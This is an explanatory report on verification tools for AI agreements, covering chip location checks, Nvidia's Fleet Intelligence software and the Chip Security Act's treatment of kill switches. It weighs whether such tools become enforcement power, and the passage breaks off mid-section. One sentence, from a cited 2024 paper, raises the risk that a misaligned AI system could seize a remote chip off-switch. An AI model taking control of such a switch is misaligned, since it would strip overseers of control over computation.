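# Verification Infrastructure for AI Agreements as Latent Enforcement Capacity

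## How tools for checking could become tools for stopping

Verification tools for artificial intelligence (AI) are technical and institutional means of checking whether AI developers do what they have promised or declared. Engineers, companies and governments have proposed or built several, including software that estimates where a chip is, counts of the computation a developer uses, controls inside the chips, and shared testing of finished models. Supporters see these tools as the basis for any agreement between rivals who distrust each other. Critics reply that, as soon as the tools exist, they give some authority the technical means to license or halt AI development, even if everyone meant them for research or voluntary use.

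### Chips, data centres and compute

AI chips are expensive processors made for the repetitive arithmetic of modern AI. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply the power, cooling and fast networking the chips need. Developers use them for training and inference. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model on questions or tasks, and a single copy needs only a small fraction of that hardware. People in the field call computing power "compute" and count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

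A developer also needs data and algorithms, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a government would find compute the easiest of the three to govern. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 of the size class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out by unplugging it, but anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms make chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a response from a critic of such regulation,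 agrees that hardware is easy to restrict.

All this applies better to training a model than to running one. Once somebody publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), copies can spread to computers that no regulator knows about. A state that wants to prevent a dangerous model has its best chance before training ends, which is why many proposals start with chips.

### Checking, stopping and the capacity in between

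Verification means checking whether a party does what it has promised or declared. Enforcement means stopping a violation or penalizing whoever commits it. An old mechanical electricity meter verifies without enforcing, because it shows how much power a household has used but doesn't stop the household from using more. A speed bump slows every car, speeding or not, and keeps no record, so it enforces without verifying.

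Many newer electricity meters also contain a switch that lets the supplier cut off the house from a distance. The supplier may have no legal right to use the switch, and may have installed the meter only for billing, but the ability is there. That is latent enforcement capacity: the ability to compel or stop that a tool gives its controller before any rule authorises that use. When Sastry and colleagues warn about remote off-switches in AI chips, they cite a 2010 paper on smart electricity grids by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, *Who Controls the off Switch?*

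The debate over AI has its own vocabulary for the tools and for what may become of them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hardware-enabled mechanism | A function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports on its use or limits it |
| Chip location verification | Checking that a chip is where its owner says, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places |
| Attestation | A cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity |
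| Offline licensing | A design in which a chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed licence, with no live connection needed |
| Compute accounting | Measuring and reporting how much computation a developer owns or uses |
| Compute threshold | An amount of computation above which a rule applies |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release |
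| Chokepoint | A part of a network that others depend on and whose controller can cut them off |
| Function creep | The gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one |

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely write the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. The tool reveals who is doing what.
2. The information, or the hardware itself, gives a lever over that activity.
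3. Some authority controls the lever.
4. Using the lever later costs less than building it from nothing would have.
5. A crisis or a change of government supplies the motive.

If the first three premises hold, the authority already has latent enforcement capacity. Predicting that it will use that capacity also requires the other two premises. People often argue about the prediction when they disagree only about the capacity, or the other way round.

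What a tool reveals, and whether it gives its user power to stop computation, are mostly technical questions that an engineer could answer by examining the system. A register of chips gives little such power, because a regulator can use it to find the right building but still needs inspectors, a court order or a willing data-centre owner to stop anything. Sastry and colleagues describe a design that gives much more. A small processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator renews from time to time, and the chip slows down or stops when the certificate expires.

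Who gets to stop a computing job is a political matter, though engineers can limit the options. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a large job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They acknowledge that this would stop any one actor from going ahead alone but would also give everyone with a veto enormous power.

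The premise about cost is partly about engineering and partly about politics. Designing a feature into chips and getting them into data centres takes years, while a new rule about an existing feature can take days. Supporters make a similar point as a recommendation. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI. He writes that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A soon, and that the idea until then is to take "low-risk, reversible steps" that make decisive moves possible later. Barnett (2026) also wants to preserve the option of restraint. A sceptic could quote either of them to support the fourth premise.

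A state's motives for keeping an agreement or abusing its verification tools are political. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), a critique of Plan A, argues that monitoring can help to show a violation but cannot explain why a state should go on accepting the deal. Likewise, a register of chips does not make a state want to seize them. But a state's motives can change quickly. The Trump administration spent two years arguing against AI regulation. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the former White House official Chris McGuire dated the change of policy to only a few months earlier. By July, MacCarthy (2026) was writing of a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models.

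### Why chips are not like uranium

The fullest sceptical statement is a LessWrong forum essay, *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, whose author helped lead the advice to the US government on chip export controls. Advocates of slowing AI often present a choice between accepting a large risk of catastrophe and slowing down at the loss of a little time. The essay objects that this leaves out the controls needed to slow down. Severe controls over the world's compute would give great power to whoever ran them, and at a time of democratic backsliding, those people might use it to make their own rule permanent. The author thinks the result could be worse than no future at all, and guesses that such controls would probably add more risk than they removed.

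The author argues that a government can't control what people do with AI chips without intruding on those people, because the chips are a general-purpose technology. Defenders of strict controls often point to uranium, which states have monitored for decades without becoming tyrannies. The author replies that uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Because only the electricity is general-purpose, inspectors can track the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity.

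This rests on the author's technical claim that no known method can identify or block only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all other uses. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who had worked on ways to check training runs, hoped for such a method, and so did the author. After months of looking, the author concluded that one probably didn't exist, and knew of no real precedent in the history of computing.

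One common reply is that AI chips are rare and specialised. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and needs a data centre's power and cooling, and concludes that tracking such chips would have few side effects. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Sastry paper, said in the interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after* that the chips inside tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine, while the controls concern chips for training AI in data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up under 1% of all high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

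This answers a fear that officials will license laptops, but not the essay's concern about what people do with the chips, since millions of people can use a few data centres. The 2026 critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same concern about Plan A, which would let governments tap the data flowing through the machines that run AI models. If most business, engineering and political work comes to pass through those machines, the critique argues, the taps will reach nearly everything. Plan A promises that some consumer services will keep no record of conversations, but the critique calls the privacy part "completely detachable". The plan has elaborate provisions to stop a country from leaving the deal, but none to stop one from dropping that promise.

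The technical claim has held up less evenly. Some useful checks need no access to content. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that a cluster serving customers has constant internet traffic, while a cluster training a model mostly reads data stored on site, so a data-centre operator can often tell the two apart without reading any of the content. This check does not separate a dangerous training run from a harmless one, which is the distinction the essay's author looked for and could not find.

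Of the five premises, the essay mainly supports the second, that a lever strong enough to stop the dangerous uses will also catch many others. It contains little about drift from mild tools to severe ones. Its author accepts some export controls and "know-your-customer" rules, which require sellers to establish who their buyers are. Both are verification tools of a kind. The author could not consistently accept them if every such tool led to draconian control, so the essay is best read as a case against severe controls. The claim that milder controls grow into severe ones needs evidence from elsewhere.

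### What supporters conceded in 2024

Supporters of compute governance had listed many of the same dangers. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Sastry, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, is an early and unusually frank example. It notes that several co-authors worked at OpenAI, calls suspicion of bias healthy, and says that no author necessarily endorses every statement.

The first risk on the paper's list is loss of privacy, since records of computation can expose what people and companies are doing. The data that developers give a regulator can also leak to commercial rivals or foreign governments. Rules for access to compute might slow an economy that has grown by using compute without needing permission, and a reporting threshold that covers only the largest users today may cover much of the industry as compute use grows. Power may also become concentrated if companies capture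 the regulator, or if officials use control over compute to suppress dissent or entrench themselves. With remote enforcement, the paper adds, criminals or even a misaligned AI system might gain control of the off-switch.

Five safeguards follow. The paper would have regulators:

- leave consumer hardware and non-AI chips alone;
- use methods that protect privacy, ideally ones that tell a regulator only whether a computation complied;
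- keep compute controls for harms too large to punish or compensate afterwards;
- review the thresholds and lists at least once a year;
- work within legal limits on their powers, with judicial review, inspectors general, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

Most of these safeguards are promises about conduct. A later legislature can repeal a limit on a regulator's powers, and a later regulator can lower a threshold. Only the privacy methods change what the tool itself can do, because a device that outputs only a single yes or no can't give a new government any more information. Sastry and colleagues recommend those methods "if feasible and secure", but the LessWrong essay expresses doubt that they are feasible.

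Even the exemption for consumer hardware may not last. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation each year, and the paper accepts that consumer machines and AI machines may become harder to tell apart. Plan A already allows for this. By its estimate, training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, and if production of such devices looked likely to double, governments might cap it or require redesigned chips. The controls would then spread because the technology had changed, without anyone abusing them. A sceptic should find that more worrying than deliberate abuse, since an election can remove an abusive government but can't reverse a change in technology.

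### The case for having the tools

Without verification tools, a government that becomes alarmed about AI may have no option between doing nothing and using crude force. Officials enforcing export controls, for example, cannot see what a chip abroad is doing, so they restrict who may buy one, and harmless buyers lose out along with dangerous ones. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls the US controls on China "too blunt an instrument" for this reason. Sastry and colleagues suggest that finer tools might permit more trade. For example, a chip that could connect at full speed only to a limited number of others would suit most customers but be of little use for training a leading model.

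The June 2026 order was a crude use of this kind of force. It was an "is informed" letter, an old device of export law that imposes a licence requirement on a company by notifying it. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so, as McGuire pointed out, Anthropic would have had to establish who every user was. Anthropic instead withdrew the models from everyone. An essay for the Harvard Law Review described the effect as withdrawing a technology worldwide by secret letter. Anthropic later restored Fable with added safeguards.

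Sceptics and supporters can both cite this episode, which shows that a government can halt the use of a leading model without any purpose-built tool, so long as the company is within its jurisdiction. A new tool adds precision, and perhaps reach over chips abroad. Supporters count precision as a gain for liberty because fewer bystanders suffer. But bluntness also restrains governments, because an order that cuts off every customer provokes political opposition, while one that quietly stops a single cluster may provoke almost none. The main disagreement is over whether more precise tools lead to less coercion or to more frequent coercion, and neither side can settle it by describing the tools.

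Alexander defends Plan A by comparing it to the regulation of ordinary industries. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as American makers and sellers of controlled medicines do, and drug regulation has produced a lot of paperwork but not a police state. He expects the chip industry to move from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. The comparison works well for registration and inspection, but less well for Plan A's most powerful element, chips that either China or the United States could halt at any time. Drug regulators can close a pharmacy, but they have no similar control over drugs that have already been sold.

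He also argues that refusing such controls does not keep power dispersed. He thinks the AI race, if left alone, may end with one company, or one company and its government, holding most of the power that sceptics fear giving to a regulator. One of Plan A's authors argued similarly in reply to the critique of the surveillance risks. He granted that governments might start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but asked whether that was equally true of every alternative. The question is fair and bears on whether to accept the danger, but it doesn't help establish how large the danger is.

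### Five questions for any verification tool

The premises can only be judged for a particular tool, because a location check and an off-switch differ in nearly every way that matters. Five questions help apply the argument to a given tool.

1. **What does it reveal?** A chip's country, a developer's total compute and the text of a conversation are very different things to know.
2. **What can it stop without the operator's cooperation?** If the answer is nothing, the controller has information and must find its lever elsewhere. Political scientists draw a similar line in financial networks between a "panopticon" effect, which comes from seeing the traffic, and a "chokepoint" effect, which comes from being able to block it.
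3. **Who controls it?** The controller may be the chip's owner, its manufacturer, one government or several acting together. A manufacturer's control may become a government's if the law can compel the manufacturer.
4. **What legal or political step is still missing?** A statute that needs a legislative majority is a real barrier. A letter from an official who already has the authority is a thin one.
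5. **Did its use widen after it was built?** This is the only question about history, and it tests the prediction that capacity leads to use. It also needs care, since a later and harsher rule may have come about without the earlier tool. Function creep requires that the tool's existence made the wider use easier or more likely.

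## Nvidia's location software, from optional to required

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gives data-centre operators free software called Fleet Intelligence, which reports on the condition and location of their chips. The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 the company said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install it.

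The reason for tracking chips is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The piece is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote a report on chip tracking with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He explains that a chip sold abroad may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, works from tips, trade data, intelligence and visits to foreign sites. A cheap way to detect chips in the wrong country would give its investigators leads.

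### How a reply time limits distance

The method that CSET rates most highly needs no satellite and no new hardware. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it, the method relies on "landmark" servers, whose positions the checker already knows. One check goes like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
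2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The measured time covers the trip out and back, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 20 ms to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur by fibre, and a reply after 10 ms would show that the chip is not in mainland China.

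A slow reply proves much less, because cables seldom run straight, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. A chip in the next building might take 30 ms to answer, and its operator could also delay the reply on purpose. But the operator can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so the check still works against a smuggler. A chip in Shenzhen can seem farther from Kuala Lumpur than it is, but not nearer. (Radio links are about 50% faster than fibre, so a checker worried about a very determined cheat would allow 150 km per millisecond.) If a chip always replies slowly, an inspector has reason to ask about it, but not proof that it is abroad.

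With several servers, the checker can draw a circle around each and look where the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

All of this depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Someone who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer promptly as if it were the chip, while the real chip ran in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

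### Where the 20-mile figure comes from

In covering Nvidia's announcement, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gave the accuracy of location checking as about 20 miles at best. It took the figure from Tech Times, which credited CSET. CSET was assessing timed replies as a general method, so the figure is not a measurement of Fleet Intelligence, although Voltgrid's summary puts the two side by side.

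A hard limit of 20 miles (32 km) would require a reply within about a third of a millisecond. That leaves almost no time for routers or the signature, which helps explain the words "at best". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, gives a looser figure of about 50 miles. Either range is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably separate two data centres in the same city, so a chip could move from an approved tenant's building to an unapproved one without the check detecting it.

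CSET compared timed replies with inspections in person, by post and by video, with inventory software, and with other ways of locating a chip. Only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. It still wanted inspectors to follow up on leads from the timed replies.

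### What Fleet Intelligence records

It is less clear than the coverage suggests whether Fleet Intelligence uses timed replies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, citing a December 2025 Reuters story, described a feature that would estimate a chip's rough position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's later descriptions of the product emphasized other aspects.

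The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each machine that holds AI chips. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent records the machine's name and public internet address, every chip's serial number, its software versions, and a stream of readings, including clock speed, temperature and memory in use. An internet address usually indicates a country, but an operator can disguise it by sending traffic through a relay elsewhere. If Fleet Intelligence locates chips by such records, it resembles the inventory software that CSET judged insufficiently secure, and the 20-mile figure does not apply to it.

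The software is better at establishing a chip's identity than its location. Nvidia explained how attestation works when it released the software to all customers in May 2026. The chip measures its own firmware (the low-level software that runs it), signs the measurements with a certificate built into the device and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the chip is. It works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, from an older generation, can report its condition through Fleet Intelligence but doesn't support attestation there, even though engineers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s.

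Nvidia hosts the readings on its own cloud service, where the customer views them on a dashboard. A cloud company can set alerts on machines its tenants use. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from every installation. BIS sees records when it audits a customer. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether the agency will get anything more.

The agent collects far more than a location check needs, though not the content of anybody's computation. Anyone with a few months of readings for a whole cluster could probably work out how hard its chips had run and for how long, which is most of what compute accounting requires. Nvidia gathers these readings for maintenance, where they are useful because a hot or idle chip costs its owner money. But an auditor who obtained them would learn how much AI work a customer does as well as where its chips are.

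### From December 2025 to November 2026

US officials wanted chip tracking before Nvidia offered any. In August 2025, a senior official said the government was exploring software or physical changes to chips to track them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). On 9 December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in and help prevent smuggling.

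In its own announcement that month, Nvidia instead called the product an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping chips working properly and in use, and did not mention export control. The company added that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

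The first reported requirement came eleven months later and applied only in Southeast Asia. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could still decline to register if they went without partner status.

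Nvidia announced the wider requirement on 30 November, saying it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, unlike a general cloud company such as Amazon. Under a heading about combating smuggling, Nvidia now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number was growing. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the affected chips or specify a penalty for refusing.

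Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the new measures as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

### The remote access rule

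Eleven days earlier, on 19 November, a US rule had taken effect that made Nvidia's foreign customers matter more. Export controls had governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. BIS wrote the rule to close that gap.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from countries already barred from buying those chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Both requirements apply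 to the shipment, although the concern is who will use the chips after they arrive. Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide and supported legislation to give it a firmer legal basis.

Fleet Intelligence helps with part of this. Suppose BIS licenses a shipment to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The export papers can list the chips' serial numbers, and the software can later produce an inventory with the same numbers and the time each machine last checked in. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, customers can request that inventory as a document signed with an Nvidia certificate, which lets an auditor detect any later changes. If forty chips on the export papers are missing from the inventory, or have not checked in for a month, BIS knows where to send an inspector. A smuggler will not install the agent on a stolen chip, so the useful evidence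 is mostly that chips are missing from the inventory or have stopped checking in.

The software does much less to show who is renting the chips. A chip that never leaves Johor can work for a developer in Beijing without its location raising suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection to location mandates, noting that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or might belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. To enforce the new rule on remote users, BIS needs the cloud company's customer records and some confidence that the names in them are real. TechPowerUp wrote that Fleet Intelligence would help apply the remote access rule, but Nvidia announced the two measures separately and claimed only that the software would help against smuggling and diversion.

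### What Nvidia can stop

Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a chip. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and unable to change a chip's configuration or operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that if Nvidia found its chips in China through the service, it could try to learn how they got there but could not disable them. Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can check Nvidia's description.

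The published code covers the agent but not the firmware, which Nvidia also writes. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that adding a location check to existing chips would take only a firmware update and little work. Nvidia could presumably add other functions the same way, including one that stops a chip from running, and it would not need Fleet Intelligence to do so. Customers would still have to install the update, and no evidence suggests that Nvidia plans one.

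The remaining pressure is commercial, and it could be severe for a neocloud, which makes its money by renting out recent chips and so has to keep buying them. Nvidia can withhold the next delivery, and it can withhold partner status, as it reportedly began to do in Southeast Asia. Refusing to repair a chip that turned up in the wrong place would be a weaker form of pressure. Nvidia could do this, since it lists warranty claims and returns among its reasons for recording serial numbers, but it has not announced any such policy. None of these measures affects a chip that is already running, so a neocloud that broke with Nvidia could keep renting out its existing stock for years, until the hardware became uncompetitive.

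An implicit threat can be enough to make a company willing to use the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. No regulator had told him to use Fleet Intelligence, but he needed licences, and he said that if promising to use it would help to get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

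BIS decides which Nvidia chips may be exported to which countries, and it can attach conditions to a licence. It can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company by letter, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. BIS could therefore make Fleet Intelligence a condition of exporting new chips without waiting for Congress, where a bill to mandate location checks is pending. China can pressure Nvidia not to track its chips. It summoned the company's representatives in the summer of 2025 over American plans for location tracking, and Nvidia has to consider both governments if it wants to sell in both countries.

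### Whether the use widened

In under twelve months, the software went from a free option to a reported condition of partner status in one region, and then to an announced requirement for a class of companies outside the United States. The existing tool made this easier, because Nvidia could respond to a political crisis by requiring a product that already worked and covered 100,000 chips, instead of only promising to develop one. This supports the sceptic's premises about cost and motive. It is weaker evidence that the tool caused the requirement, because officials had been asking for chip tracking since before the launch and might have forced Nvidia to build it anyway.

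Whether the purpose changed is harder to judge. Nvidia's own announcements suggest that it changed from maintenance to export control, and a customer who installed the agent in May 2026 to watch for overheating could fairly complain of function creep. But Reuters and the officials who wanted the location feature linked it to smuggling from the start. This fits the evidence better, and it would mean that the purpose stayed the same while Nvidia became more open about it. Either way, the use has stayed within export control, and nobody has proposed using Fleet Intelligence to limit the size of a training run or to license a model.

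The requirement also does not apply to the American companies that train most of the leading models. Export law gives BIS less authority over chips that American companies buy and run in the United States, so a domestic version would need Nvidia's consent or new legislation, though not new software. Lambda, an American cloud company, tested Fleet Intelligence before its general release and uses it voluntarily.

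## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

Nvidia can drop its location requirement at any time, and BIS could do the same with a licence condition. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 with a bipartisan group of lawmakers. Reuters (2025) reported that day that it would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but leaders of both houses had reportedly agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

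The first draft of the Chip Security Act ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work, which shows that legislators hoped location checks would lead to such measures. The study also raised the possibility that sceptics fear, kill switches that let somebody disable a chip remotely. Two months later, before passing anything, legislators added a clause disavowing kill switches.

### How the bill changed

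The table compares four versions. The first is Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* from May 2025. The second is a replacement text dated 15 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). The third is the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises its main provisions. The fourth is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he drafted in June for the defence bill. In the table, "ping" means the timed exchange between a chip and a server at a known place, and "Commerce" means the Commerce Department.

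| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips covered** | Advanced chips on the export control list, computers containing them, and similar products | The same, but Commerce may narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres | Exported advanced AI chips | Listed products and their equivalents, if designed or marketed for data centres |
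| **Mechanisms allowed** | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical means that verifies location | Inspections, certifications by US companies, pings, or other ways to verify location | About four options, including inspections and pings; Commerce chooses | Inspections, attestations by US or other reliable companies, pings, or other ways to rule out diversion |
| **First deadline** | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
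| **Duty to report** | Licence holders report credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce must require a report whenever a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
| **Further mechanisms** | Study within one year; Commerce must require what it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce must still require what it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require additions within two more | The same, with the study repeated yearly for three years |

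The basic check became less intrusive. The first bill required a chip's location, but by March 2026 a mechanism only had to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The June amendment defines that as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the commerce secretary chooses. A check for diversion can return a simple yes or no, the kind of output Sastry and colleagues recommended.

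The provisions on records, by contrast, became broader. Both the first bill and Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user. The first bill, from May 2025, would have required only holders of export licences to supply information for it. The amendment extends the duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. A regulator with a complete record would know where the advanced American chips abroad were and who had them, even if the check on each chip revealed very little.

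Rehman, who supports a treaty to pause AI development and disclaims any legal expertise, wants to require Commerce to keep this record because it could later help verify a treaty. This would be a second use for a record that doesn't exist yet. But the record would be a poor basis for a treaty on its own, because the June amendment's requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

The reporting duty also changed. Under the May 2025 bill, an exporter had to report only if it learned that its chips had moved, reached another user or been tampered with. Under the committee text, a failed check would itself trigger a report to BIS, after a reasonable time for repairs. A data centre in Jakarta could therefore trigger a report if it lost its network connection and its chips stopped answering pings. The operator would in effect have to keep proving that its chips were not in China. The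 June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to impose this reporting duty.

Rehman mainly objects to the act's long timeline. If it became law in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the inspections are only "periodic", since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first.

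The June amendment allows further delay by letting the commerce secretary waive any requirement that places an undue burden on American competitiveness and meets two other tests. The secretary must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee text would cost the government only $12 million through 2031.

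### What the kill-switch clause does

Huizenga's amendment ends its chip rules with a list of things it must not be read as directing the secretary to do. One is to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a device from working outside a set area.) Another is to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The July 2025 draft contained nearly the same list.

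Lawyers call such a clause a rule of construction because it governs how courts and officials read a law. Under this clause, an official who wanted exported chips to shut down outside approved countries could not claim that Congress had ordered it. But the clause lacks the "may not" wording of a prohibition, so it leaves open whether the secretary may choose to require kill switches.

That gap matters because of the further mechanisms. Commerce must study how to improve the first mechanisms, including by any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. A lock that disables a stolen chip fits that description. If the secretary finds an improvement appropriate, the secretary "may" require it in every exported chip. The government could argue that the clause does not apply, because allowing the secretary to require something is not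 the same as directing the secretary to require it. A chipmaker would reply that Congress had named kill switches as something it did not want, and that the improvements are supposed to help detect diversion. The chipmaker seems to have the better argument but might have trouble getting a court to hear it, because the amendment adopts a section of existing export law that exempts such decisions from the usual rules on judicial review.

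Officials may not need the act to require a shutdown function. The same list preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers and would not prevent BIS from making such a function a condition of an export licence.

Congress could also delete the clause later or pass a law that required more. Either change would need votes in both houses and normally the president's signature, but legislators could attach it to the defence bill, which passes every year and which hardly anyone in Washington is willing to block.

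The May 2025 bill would have directed the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. Commerce would then have had to require whatever additions it found appropriate, for any national security or foreign policy goal the secretary chose, so officials would not have needed the arguments above. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, had told Reuters earlier that month that he wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

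The July draft appears to remove both subjects of study, and neither is in the June 2026 amendment. Sceptics were right that some supporters of location checks also wanted a way to disable chips. But their theory is that a mild tool will grow into a severe one, and here the severe proposal came first and later drafts dropped it.

Some of the groundwork for a kill switch would remain. If Commerce chose pings, each exported data-centre chip would run firmware that answers a trusted server, and officials could have a list of every chip's location. A ping can't stop a chip, so engineers would still have to add a command that does. That would be less work than starting from nothing, which is consistent with the premise about cost.

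### The defence bill in December 2026

Huizenga had already tried to attach the act to the previous year's defence bill with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but the amendment did not become law. Sponsors of stalled bills compete for a place in the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century.

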